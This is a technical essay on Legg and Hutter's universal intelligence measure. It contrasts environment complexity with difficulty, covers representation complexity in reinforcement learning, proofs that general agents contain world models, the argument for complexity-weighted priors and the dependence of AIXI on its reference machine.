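Under Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward, an environment's difficulty can depend on when it gives rewards. Suppose an environment repeats an incompressible block of 1,000 bits forever and gives a reward of 1/N for each correct guess among the first N. A short policy can always assume the smallest period that fits what it has seen. Apart from the first guess, each mistake rules out a period below 1,000, so the policy makes at most 1,000 mistakes. If N is a million, it loses at most 0.001 of the reward and is acceptable at ε = 0.01. If N is 1,000, the rewards end after one pass through the block. The short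 policy is then right about half the time, and a policy that is right 90% of the time must have hundreds of bits of the block built in. Reducing N from a million to 1,000 therefore makes the environment far more difficult but barely changes its complexity.

The universal learner in Legg's lemma would need far more time, because it can make a mistake for every program that comes before the right one in its order. If the right program has 100 bits, there may be about 10^30 earlier programs. The resulting bound on mistakes is valid in the long run but puts almost no limit on mistakes in an episode of realistic length.

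In some environments, a single mistake can't be undone. Suppose that in one world the left door leads to full reward and the right door to none, with no way back, and that in another world the doors are reversed. Each world is very easy, since "go left" or "go right" solves it, but no learner can be acceptable in both at a small tolerance. A learner's length is an upper bound on difficulty only for the environments in which that learner succeeds.

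### Chess and the cost of search

The search policy in the proof of the upper bound is short because it does all its computation at run time. The exhaustive search that gives chess a low D is short for the same reason, since it needs little more than the short rules of the game. Hernández-Orallo points out that his upper bound does not hold for measures that include computing time, such as Kt.

If an environment allows *a* actions and *o* observations at each step, the search examines about (*a*·*o*)^*t* histories over a horizon of *t* steps. Each extra step adds log₂(*a*·*o*) to the logarithm of the running time, whereas K(*t*) grows only logarithmically in *t*. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position, so 80 moves, counting both players, give about 10^123 lines of play. Searching them all adds about 410 to Kt.

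Kt adds only the logarithm of running time to program length, so a fast chess program scores better than the hopelessly slow search only if it is less than about 410 bits, or 51 bytes, longer. Real chess programs are much longer than that. Kt therefore doesn't capture the sense in which chess is hard for a player with a clock. To capture that, one has to limit the running time and ask how long a policy must be to play well within the limit.

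There may be no short policy that plays chess both well and quickly, but nobody has proved this. Kosoy notes that replacing the exhaustive search with a heuristic keeps the policy short, because the policy is at most as long as the environment's description and the heuristic combined. Whether such a policy plays well depends on the heuristic.

### Worlds where every small circuit plays badly

For some families of environments, no fast heuristic is good enough, given an assumption that most complexity theorists accept. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) proved this for environments whose states consist of many bits, where each bit of the next state depends on only a few bits of the current state, the action and chance. Such an environment has a short description even though the number of states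 is exponential in the number of bits. The paper measures a policy by the size of the Boolean circuit, a network of simple logical operations, that computes it. A small circuit is both compact and fast.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that some problem solvable with polynomial memory has no polynomial-size circuits (PSPACE is not contained in P/poly). Under this assumption, there is a family of such environments, one for each size n, with the following property. For any polynomials p and q, there are infinitely many n for which no circuit of size p(n) computes a policy that earns more than 1/q(n) of the optimal expected reward.

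The construction turns a conversation, called an Arthur–Merlin game, into an environment. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that a statement is true. Arthur can flip coins but has only polynomial time. The environment plays Arthur, the agent plays Merlin, and the agent is rewarded when Arthur is convinced. Every problem solvable with polynomial memory has such a game, in which Merlin can convince Arthur of true statements but will almost certainly fail with false ones. If a small circuit played Merlin even moderately well, one could run it against a simulated Arthur many times and check whether Arthur was ever convinced. That would decide the problem with a small circuit, contrary to the assumption.

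Earlier results had shown only that it is hard to compute a good policy from the environment's description. A compact policy might still always exist, just as a valid colouring of a graph is compact but may be hard to find. Allender and colleagues ruled this out for policies represented as circuits. Their environments are nevertheless easy when difficulty is measured by program length, because a fixed program can generate the whole family from n, so both K and D grow only about as fast as log n. A table with an answer for every state would be quick to consult but exponentially long.

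### Comparing models, policies and value functions

A similar question arises in research on the representation complexity of the functions that practical algorithms learn. These functions are the model (the environment's transitions and rewards), the optimal policy, and the optimal value function (the total future reward attainable from each state, or from each state and action). In program length, the optimal policy and value function can exceed the model by at most a fixed amount, because the same search program can compute both from the model. This limit does not hold when complexity is measured with circuits or neural networks.

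Dong and colleagues give an example in which the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. One action shifts all the digits one place to the left and drops the first. The other does the same and then adds 2^−H, where H is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The agent earns a reward when the first digit is 1, minus a small charge for using the second action. The digit now in place H + 1 will reach the front in H steps, and taking the second action now flips it. The best policy is to take the second action exactly when that digit is 0.

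The graph of each action's transition rule has at most three straight pieces, while the graph of the optimal policy has 2^(H+1). With H = 20, the policy switches back and forth about two million times as the state goes from 0 to 1. Any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H, so a neural network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide to earn that much. The number of pieces measures how badly the optimal policy suits such a network. The policy's difficulty in the sense of D is still very low, because it can be written as the one-line program "check digit H + 1".

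The effect also occurs in randomly generated environments. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 environments whose transition rules had at most four pieces. With a horizon of 10 steps, 8.6% of them had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When the environments were generated with a method designed to make the transitions fluctuate more, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

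In one generated environment, the optimal policy had 765 pieces. A standard algorithm that learns a value function did not come close to the best reward, even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million episodes. It came close when it also planned three steps ahead with a learned model. Like the search policy in the upper bound, this more practical planner stores a simple model but needs more computing time. However, a network of that width can represent far more than 765 pieces, so the problem may have been the training rather than the network's capacity. On realistic robot tasks, Dong and colleagues found no case where a large enough network could not match the best known performance.

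Later work measured complexity by circuit size instead of counting pieces. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) constructs environments whose model can be represented by constant-depth circuits of polynomial size, while the optimal value function needs exponential size at constant depth. Feng and Zhong (2023) object in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* that this gap depends on which gates the circuits can use. Adding majority-vote gates makes the value function easy to represent, and ordinary neural networks can imitate such gates.

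Their own example is built on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions. The state contains a formula with n variables and n conditions, and an assignment that starts as all zeros. On the first move the agent can give up, which earns 0.5. Otherwise it sets the variables one at a time and earns 1 if the final assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Continuing is the best first move exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Their Theorem 3.3 states that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the transitions and rewards, while computing the optimal first action and the optimal value at that step are both NP-complete. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest among those whose solutions are easy to check. A short program can still play perfectly by trying all 2^n assignments.

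In a second family of environments, the optimal policy is easy to compute and only the optimal value is hard. The state contains a logic circuit whose gates the agent evaluates one by one, and the reward depends on whether the final output is 1. The agent only has to pick a gate whose inputs are already known, which it can do without knowing the output. But the optimal value depends on the output, and computing that value is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time and probably can't be sped up much by parallel computing.

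| Environments | Measure | Model | Optimal policy | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits (Dong and colleagues) | Linear pieces | At most 3 per action | 2^(H+1) | A fractal |
| Zhu and colleagues | Size at constant depth | Polynomial | Not studied | Exponential |
| 3-SAT (Feng and Zhong) | Computational complexity | Constant depth, polynomial size | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Circuit evaluation (Feng and Zhong) | Computational complexity | Constant depth, polynomial size | Constant depth, polynomial size | P-complete |

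Feng and Zhong suggest that models are generally the easiest to represent, policies are harder and value functions are the hardest. They tested this on four simulated robots by fitting networks of various sizes to each function. The error was always largest for the value function and smallest for the transitions and rewards. The policy came from a trained agent, so it may not have been optimal. This order describes worlds with simple rules and far-reaching consequences, but it does not hold in general, because irrelevant detail can make a model arbitrarily complex without affecting the policy or the value.

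*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a paper on training language models, applies the result on value functions to networks that predict a value in one pass. It concludes that estimating values may take more step-by-step reasoning than such a network can express.

### Unproved assumptions

Every claim that small circuits or networks cannot represent a policy in the 3-SAT and Arthur–Merlin environments rests on unproved assumptions. For neural networks, Feng and Zhong assume that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot solve NP-complete problems. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough, much like an artificial neuron. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), researchers are still trying to find an explicit function that requires more than polynomial size even for two-layer threshold circuits.

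Known lower bounds for general Boolean circuits are weaker still. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli et al., 2026) reports that the best lower bound for functions computable in polynomial time is about 3.5n gates for n input bits. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proof concerns circuits that add and multiply, which may be much weaker than Boolean ones, and P versus NP remains open (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026).

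Widely used assumptions of this kind can be false. The exponential time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, is a polynomial times

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The same algorithm finds the best first move in Feng and Zhong's 3-SAT environment faster than trying all assignments. Their theorem still holds, because the problem is NP-complete and the running time grows faster than any polynomial. But the refutation changed what a short policy can achieve in a given time without changing the environment or its complexity.

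## When good solutions must encode the environment

When an environment has a single fixed reward, a policy can ignore almost everything else about it. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much information an optimal policy gives about its environment. Suppose an environment has S states and A actions, and all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. Learning which policy is optimal then gives exactly S · log₂ A bits of information about the environment, for any reward that differs between at least two states. This is because swapping actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is, so each of the A^S policies is optimal in an equal share of environments.

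With 20 states and 5 actions, the optimal policy carries about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. A table listing one action per state also takes about 46 bits, so no single reward of this kind can require a much longer policy.

### One agent, many goals

An agent that has to pursue many different goals in the same environment needs to know much more about it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *General agents contain world models* for environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state, and the probability of each next state depends only on that state and the action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The environment has no reward of its own. The agent is given a goal instead, and chooses its actions based on that goal and the history.

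The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of such sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as when a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

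Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. By Theorem 1, a fixed procedure can calculate an estimate P̂ of this probability from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. Goals a hundred times as deep reduce it to 0.0075. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives the same 0.075 bound if it maintains that rate for goals up to depth 901. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works or how it learned.

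### How choices reveal probabilities

The procedure is to give the agent either-or goals and observe its first action. Suppose P is the probability that a door opens when the agent pulls a lever. The agent must start with action a or b, then pull the lever N times. Its first action is a bet on how many times the door will open. The agent succeeds if it starts with a and the door opens at most k times, or if it starts with b and the door opens more than k times.

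The procedure raises k step by step until the agent first bets on "at most k". An optimal agent switches at the median number of openings, which is close to P · N, so the switching point divided by N estimates P. An agent with a positive failure rate may switch a little too early or too late, which is why δ appears in the bound.

Each pull takes two sub-goals and the opening bet takes one, so a depth of 101 allows 50 pulls. If P = 0.5, the door opens at most 24 times with probability 0.444 and more than 24 times with probability 0.556. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose the worse bet only if its chance of success is at least 90% of the better one's. Here it is 80%, so the agent must bet on "more than 24". By symmetry, it must bet on "at most 25" when k = 25, so it switches there. Given the failure rate, a switch at 25 implies that P is between about 0.485 and 0.515, so the theorem's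 error bound of 0.075 is loose here.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities for three of these amounts.

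| Steps of experience | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure nevertheless recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the agents with more experience. For agents with only 500 steps, using deeper goals hardly improved the estimates, presumably because the procedure was recovering the agents' mistaken beliefs.

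All the agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can extract a model from behaviour. It doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model still contain a model of the environment. For those agents, the evidence here is the theorem.

### Why the kind of goal matters

Theorem 2 covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent is given goals that it must achieve with its next step, and it always picks the action most likely to achieve them. Its policy puts no limits on any single transition probability P, because in a world where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Any policy for immediate goals is therefore compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1.

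The good regulator theorem of 1970 is known for the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only, under strong assumptions, that the regulator's policy is deterministic. A policy that always takes the same action would then count as a model.

A large number of goals is not enough either. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) studies how much the optimal actions for every possible reward of a given kind reveal about an environment. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, many different environments have the same optimal actions for every reward. With 20 states and 5 actions, the environments that share the same optimal actions typically form a 380-dimensional family within the 1,900-dimensional space of all environments. If rewards can also depend on the next state, the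 optimal actions determine the transition probabilities in almost every environment. Success at the either-or goals also depends on where the tested action leads.

### From recovered models to program length

Richens and colleagues do not discuss program length, but a lower bound on it follows from their theorem. This step is an inference and not a claim of their paper. Take the shortest program for a policy π that meets the failure rate, and add the fixed recovery procedure and the numbers S, A and N. Together they form a program that prints the approximate model P̂. Therefore

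length of π ≥ K(P̂) − K(S, A, N) − c,

where c is the length of the recovery procedure and some code to connect the parts. A policy that serves all these goals can't be much shorter than the shortest description of an approximately correct model. By the same search argument that gives the upper bound on D, it also doesn't need to be much longer than the exact model.

Suppose a world has 1,000 states and 10 actions, and each action in each state always leads to the same next state, but without any pattern. Describing this world takes about 10,000 · log₂ 1,000 bits, or roughly 100,000. A policy for a single reward fits in a table of about 3,300 bits, with one action per state. But because every transition probability P is 0 or 1, the error bound is zero, and the procedure can recover the world exactly using goals of depth 3, with a single trial of the tested action. Any deterministic policy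 that handles all of these goals with a failure rate below 1 therefore needs about 100,000 bits.

This result doesn't carry over directly to the difficulty D, which depends on an average score. Suppose the environment draws one of these goals at random, shows it to the agent and gives a reward of 1 for success. The agent must bet on whether a given action leads to a given state. A policy that always bets against it is right 999 times out of 1,000, so D is tiny at any ordinary tolerance. If the goal instead specifies the true next state in half of the draws, that policy is right only half the time, and a high average score requires a policy that encodes much of the transition table. Diverse goals raise difficulty towards complexity only if the score depends on the goals that test knowledge of the environment.

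The policy must also have no opportunity to learn. The recovery procedure uses the actions the agent takes before it has any history in the environment. If the goal arrives only after a long period of exploration, a short learning program can estimate the probabilities from the history, so the information about the environment is in the history rather than in the program. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) therefore examines what an agent's memory must contain if the agent observes only its own trajectory.

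*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about program length without using many goals. If a system's output is much more compressible with a regulator switched on than off, the programs for the regulator and the system very probably share information. That result shows only some overlap between the programs, whereas the bound above concerns the description of a whole approximate model.

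### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never randomises and that it sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the result requires a failure rate below 1/2, because an agent that flips a coin between the two bets always has at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about P. Below that rate, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the bound is weaker, at about 0.12 instead of 0.075 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 trials.

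The same bound holds when the agent only partially observes the state, as long as the goals still refer to the true states. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually carry out all the trials. It needs to know P only for its opening bet, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. The result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, because when every state looks the same, the optimal policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

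In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) studies goals about observations, in which the agent bets on whether a particular observation will follow a series of actions. If the agent's bets are close to optimal on average, its memory must usually distinguish between histories that call for opposite, confident bets. These bets show which outcome the agent considers more likely, but not how likely. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi also has the agent choose between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with known odds. The recovered model predicts observations but need not describe the hidden states behind them.

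Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents with a failure rate below 1/2. These goals have only two alternative sequences of successes and failures, while the either-or goals of Theorem 1 combine a huge number of them. The error shrinks roughly as log n / n.

### One agent, many environments

An agent may also have to cope with changes to its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent which does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment. Suppose the state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y within the same time step. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they are usually also compatible with Y influencing X. An agent that has to adapt when something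 interferes with X needs to know which variable influences the other.

An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to find out from experience. Legg proved a lower bound on the complexity of a predictor in this position. If it eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to m bits, its own complexity must be at least about m bits (Theorem 4.3). The proof again uses the sequence that contradicts the predictor's every guess. The predictor never learns this sequence, so the sequence must have a complexity of more than m bits. Its program is only a constant longer than the predictor, so the predictor can be at most a constant shorter than m bits.

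A predictor of about m + 2 · log₂ m bits is also enough. It stores the number of programs of up to m bits that generate infinite sequences. At each step it runs all programs of up to m bits until that many have produced enough output and then predicts using one that matches the data so far.

Legg extends the lower bound on program length to computable reinforcement learners, because choosing actions well requires predicting their rewards. But the longer program is again needed only for sequences that are practically impossible to compute. A variety of realistic environments therefore doesn't by itself require a long program if the agent has unlimited time to learn. An agent does need a long program if it must achieve a variety of goals without exploring first.

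### What the policy can leave out

An agent's policy can ignore rare transitions even when it serves every goal up to a given depth. Suppose a transition has probability P = 0.01 and the agent has a failure rate of δ = 0.1 on goals up to depth n = 101. The error bound on the estimate of P is then about 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so the agent may treat the transition as impossible. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the true value would require the same failure rate up to a depth of about 22,000.

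The policy can also leave out any feature that makes no difference to any of the goals, such as an irregular string that the environment merely displays. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish between states if the difference doesn't matter to any of its goals. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the result for such partial models. They showed that agents that can carry out a range of instructions given in language must have a predictive model, but only of the states and actions relevant to those instructions.

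Real agents are also better at some goals than at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth for a suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal. They therefore estimate each transition's probability separately, using goals that depend on that transition alone. When the agent does well on these goals, its behaviour reveals the probability accurately, but when it does badly, a false model of the environment can make the same behaviour look competent. Their method needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions pass.

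Lu and colleagues also tested agents in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, the agents consistently found near-optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agents often got stuck in loops.

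## The argument for weighting environments by complexity

The universal prior weights an environment by its full complexity, including details that a policy can ignore because they make no difference to its goals. Legg and Hutter defend this choice with an argument about what an intelligent agent should believe.

### The premises

The argument starts with an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. It has four premises:

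1. Past observations rule out some hypotheses about the environment, but many remain.
2. An intelligent agent uses Occam's razor on the remaining hypotheses and treats simpler ones as more probable.
3. A hypothesis is a model of the whole environment, not only of the parts that affect reward.
4. A measure of intelligence should reward agents, on average, for using the razor correctly.

Legg and Hutter conclude that "we must weight the environments according to their complexity, not their difficulty".

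Their evidence that intelligent agents use Occam's razor comes partly from intelligence tests. Besides number series, they cite Raven's progressive matrices, in which people continue a sequence of shapes. The correct answer always comes from the simplest pattern that fits the shapes. This shows what test designers count as intelligent, but not that simple hypotheses are more often true.

Legg and Hutter concede that a false hypothesis can lead to optimal behaviour if it is wrong only about things that don't affect reward. They reply that Occam's razor compares the complexity of hypotheses, not the complexity of good solutions.

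### The game with twenty banknotes

The argument is about reward "on average" because an intelligent choice can turn out badly. In Legg and Hutter's example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or No?" The questioner hands over the note if the player says yes and pockets it if the player says no, then does the same with each of the other notes. After a few experiments, an intelligent player says yes every time. But the questioner secretly plans to shoot the player if the answer in the thirteenth round is yes. A player not intelligent enough to see the connection between answers and money might say no in that round and survive.

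Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew. A measure based only on this game would rank the dim player higher, so a measure of intelligence has to average over many games.

Suppose each note is worth 1/20 of the total reward and being shot only ends the rewards. A player who always says yes scores 1 in the honest game and 0.6 in the game with the gun. A player who says no only in the thirteenth round scores 0.95 in both. If the gun adds 10 bits to the game's description (an invented figure), the game with the gun has about a thousandth of the honest game's weight. In the weighted average, the first player's lead of 0.05 in the honest game therefore far outweighs the loss of 0.35 in the other. The result would reverse only if the gun added fewer than three bits.

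In a mirror-image game, the questioner shoots the player for saying no in the thirteenth round. Its description is about equally long, and the player who always says yes wins by 1 to 0.6. If both games with a gun have the same weight, always saying yes is better on average, whatever that weight is.

The example supports giving simple environments more weight in the average, but it doesn't favour weighting by complexity over weighting by difficulty, because the gun makes the game both more complex and more difficult. At a tolerance of 0.05, the only acceptable policy in the game with the gun has to count to thirteen.

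### Beliefs and scores

In AIXI, the weights are the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in, while in Υ they are an examiner's decision about how much each environment counts. Legg and Hutter use the same weights for both, and explain that Υ comes from an ordering of agents that Hutter designed to reflect AIXI's equations. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of AIXI, considers the view that AIXI is optimal by construction. AIXI's top score on Υ is therefore not independent evidence that its beliefs are good.

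The argument is strong as an account of beliefs. Suppose two hypotheses fit all the data but recommend different actions. The first describes an environment with a complexity of 50 bits and a difficulty of 40, and the second describes one with a complexity of 80 bits and a difficulty of 5. Under the universal prior, the first is 2^30 times as probable as the second. An agent that halved a hypothesis's probability for each bit of difficulty rather than complexity would consider the second 2^35 times as probable as the first. That would be wishful thinking, because how easy it is to succeed in an environment is no evidence that the agent is in it.

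An examiner can weight test environments by difficulty without believing that difficult environments are likely. A driving test, for example, can include an emergency stop even though few journeys do. The argument about beliefs determines how to weight the environments only if the score is supposed to be an agent's expected success in an unknown world, and if the examiner's uncertainty about that world follows the universal prior.

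The premise that a measure should reward correct use of the razor is meant to connect the two roles. If an examiner draws environments at random with certain weights, the agent with the highest expected score is one whose prior beliefs match those weights. An examiner who wants AIXI to score highest therefore has good reason to use AIXI's prior. But a measure can reward the razor on average without using that exact prior. Weights of 2^−2K(μ), which fall by a factor of four instead of two with each extra bit, would also reward it. So would weights that give each level of difficulty a fixed share and favour simple environments within each level, at least when the competing hypotheses are equally difficult. The premise supports giving less weight to more complex environments, but it doesn't single out 2^−K(μ) or rule out taking difficulty into account as well.

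### Models that keep only what affects reward

Should the razor apply to models of the whole environment? Two years after the argument appeared, Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a version of the razor that ignores irrelevant detail. A rule Φ sorts histories into a manageable number of states, and histories that aren't worth distinguishing go into the same state. The best rule is the one with the lowest cost:

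Cost(Φ) = bits for the states + bits for the rewards + bits for Φ.

The first term is the length of a code for the state sequence, given the actions. The second is the length of a code for the rewards, given the states and actions. The cost does not include a code for the raw observations. Using too few states makes the rewards look irregular, so they need a long code, while using too many makes the code for the states long.

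In Hutter's example, a fair coin lands on 0 or 1 at every step, and the reward is twice the previous result plus the latest one. By his formulas, after 1,000 steps a rule that remembers no results needs about 2,015 bits. Remembering one result needs 2,036 bits, two need 1,096 and three need 1,279. The rule that needs the fewest bits keeps exactly the results that determine the reward.

Hutter, one of the argument's two authors, writes that the preference for simplicity here is mainly meant to help generalise well, not to save computation. He thus applies Occam's razor to models that are only good enough to predict reward. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) goes further by giving extra weight to the code for the rewards.

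*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines relevance through planning. For each state, a planner repeatedly calculates the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they always give the same results in this calculation. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can therefore use the simpler model.

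The larger the set of policies and value functions, the fewer models are equivalent to the true one. In an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and known rewards, the possible transition probabilities form a 1,900-dimensional space. If a model has to agree with the true one for five suitably independent policies and ten independent value functions, the equivalent models form a space of at most 1,000 dimensions. With twenty such functions, only the true model remains. As with agents that pursue many goals, a wider range of uses requires the model to contain more of the environment.

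Grimm and colleagues also prove that when an agent can represent only some models, the one that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent to the true model, even if another model the agent can represent is. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that models learned for value equivalence can outperform conventional models of the same capacity.

An agent can also keep beliefs about whole environments and simplify an environment only when it acts. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) presents an algorithm in which the agent starts with a prior over complete environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. Before each episode, the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, replaces it with a simplified version, and follows the best policy for that version. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression with a tolerated loss, determines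 how to simplify. The simplified version keeps as little information about the true environment as possible while keeping the expected squared error in planning calculations at or below a limit d.

Over E episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's expected total loss compared with an optimal policy is at most

√(Γ · E · R(d)) + 2EH√d.

Here R(d) is the amount of information the simplified version keeps, and Γ is an assumed limit on the squared loss per unit of information gained. The first term accounts for the reward lost while learning the simplified environment, and the second accounts for the reward lost by simplifying. With H = 10 and d = 0.0001, simplifying loses at most 0.2 per episode, out of a possible reward of 10.

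Arumugam and Van Roy allow any prior, so their result doesn't support the universal prior in particular. It does show that an agent can put less effort into irrelevant details while still assuming that a hypothesis describes the whole environment.

### Details that may matter later

An agent usually doesn't know in advance which details will affect its rewards. Hutter gives the example of a robot with a camera in an unknown environment. Its designers can list image features that might be useful, but they can't know which will be. Small differences in an image are irrelevant when driving a car, but they matter a lot when buying a painting that may be a copy. A rule that kept every feature of potential interest would have to distinguish all histories, so it wouldn't simplify anything.

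For an agent with unlimited computing power, modelling irrelevant details does not reduce accuracy. Suppose a screen shows n irregular bits that have nothing to do with the rewards. A hypothesis can either store the bits, which makes its program about n bits longer, or treat them as coin flips, which gives the observed bits a probability of 2^−n. Either way, its weight falls by a factor of about 2^n. This affects all hypotheses about the rewards equally, so their relative probabilities stay the same. But if the screen and the rewards follow a common rule, the screen provides evidence about the rewards that a model of the rewards alone would miss.

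Irrelevant details also affect Υ less than they affect the weight of a single environment. Adding a particular irregular display of n bits to a simple environment divides its weight by about 2^n, but there are 2^n possible displays. The weights of all versions, with displays of every length, add up to the weight of the original environment, up to a constant factor. A policy that ignores the display therefore gets about as much credit as it would if the weights depended only on the part of the environment that affects reward.

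These calculations favour the premise that hypotheses describe whole environments, at least for an ideal agent like AIXI. The case for leaving out details depends on limits to memory, data and computing time, which every real agent faces. But even when everything in an environment affects reward, complexity and difficulty can differ, as they do for the repeating 1,000-bit block when the agent has enough time to learn it.

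### Dependence on the reference machine

The reference machine determines which hypotheses count as simple. Its choice has a limited effect on pure prediction, because changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee and can follow a poor policy indefinitely under some reference machines.

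Their construction, the dogmatic prior, starts with any computable policy π and a small number ε. An environment ν behaves exactly like the usual universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives zero reward forever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight. ν and ξ predict the same observations as long as the agent follows π, so nothing it observes while doing so can weaken its belief in ν. With ε = 0.01, the agent expects at most about 0.0099 from deviating. If it expects 0.3 from following π, it stays with π, even if another policy would earn far more.

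In sequence prediction, AIXI can get stuck with a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, even though random guessing would do better. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guesses, but an agent may never see the evidence that would correct its beliefs, because it avoids the actions that would produce that evidence.

The machine behind such a prior needs only seven extra bits to simulate the original machine when ε = 0.01. The original machine needs a description of π to simulate the dogmatic one, so requiring short translations in both directions would exclude dogmatism about complicated policies, but not about very simple ones, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter note that such a requirement also only moves the problem to the choice of the original machine.

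The scores also depend on the machine. If AIXI uses one universal prior and the examiner another, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For example, the examiner can give nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. Every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior.

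If only the first m steps count, one choice of universal machine gives every policy the same score. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as instructions about which of the agent's actions to reverse. Every combination of reversals has the same weight, so on average the agent's actions don't affect its score. Leike describes another universal prior that prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from taking any action.

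More exploration can help the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment from its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. But Leike and Hutter point out that an agent exploring enough to overcome any prior must take actions it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Exploration also doesn't help the examiner, who still has to choose a machine to calculate Υ.

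Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of machine can change how agents rank. They suggested limiting the complexity of the machine itself, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. The order of the simple agents they considered also changed little across natural choices of machine. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that some constraint on the machine is necessary for the measure to be unbiased. Nobody has found a unique natural machine. One proposal was to use a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter report that no such distribution exists.

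Their hope seems reasonable for ordinary machines that nobody designed to favour a particular policy, but it is not a theorem. The problem is no reason to prefer weighting by difficulty, because the length of a policy also depends on the machine.

### Is simplicity a good guide?

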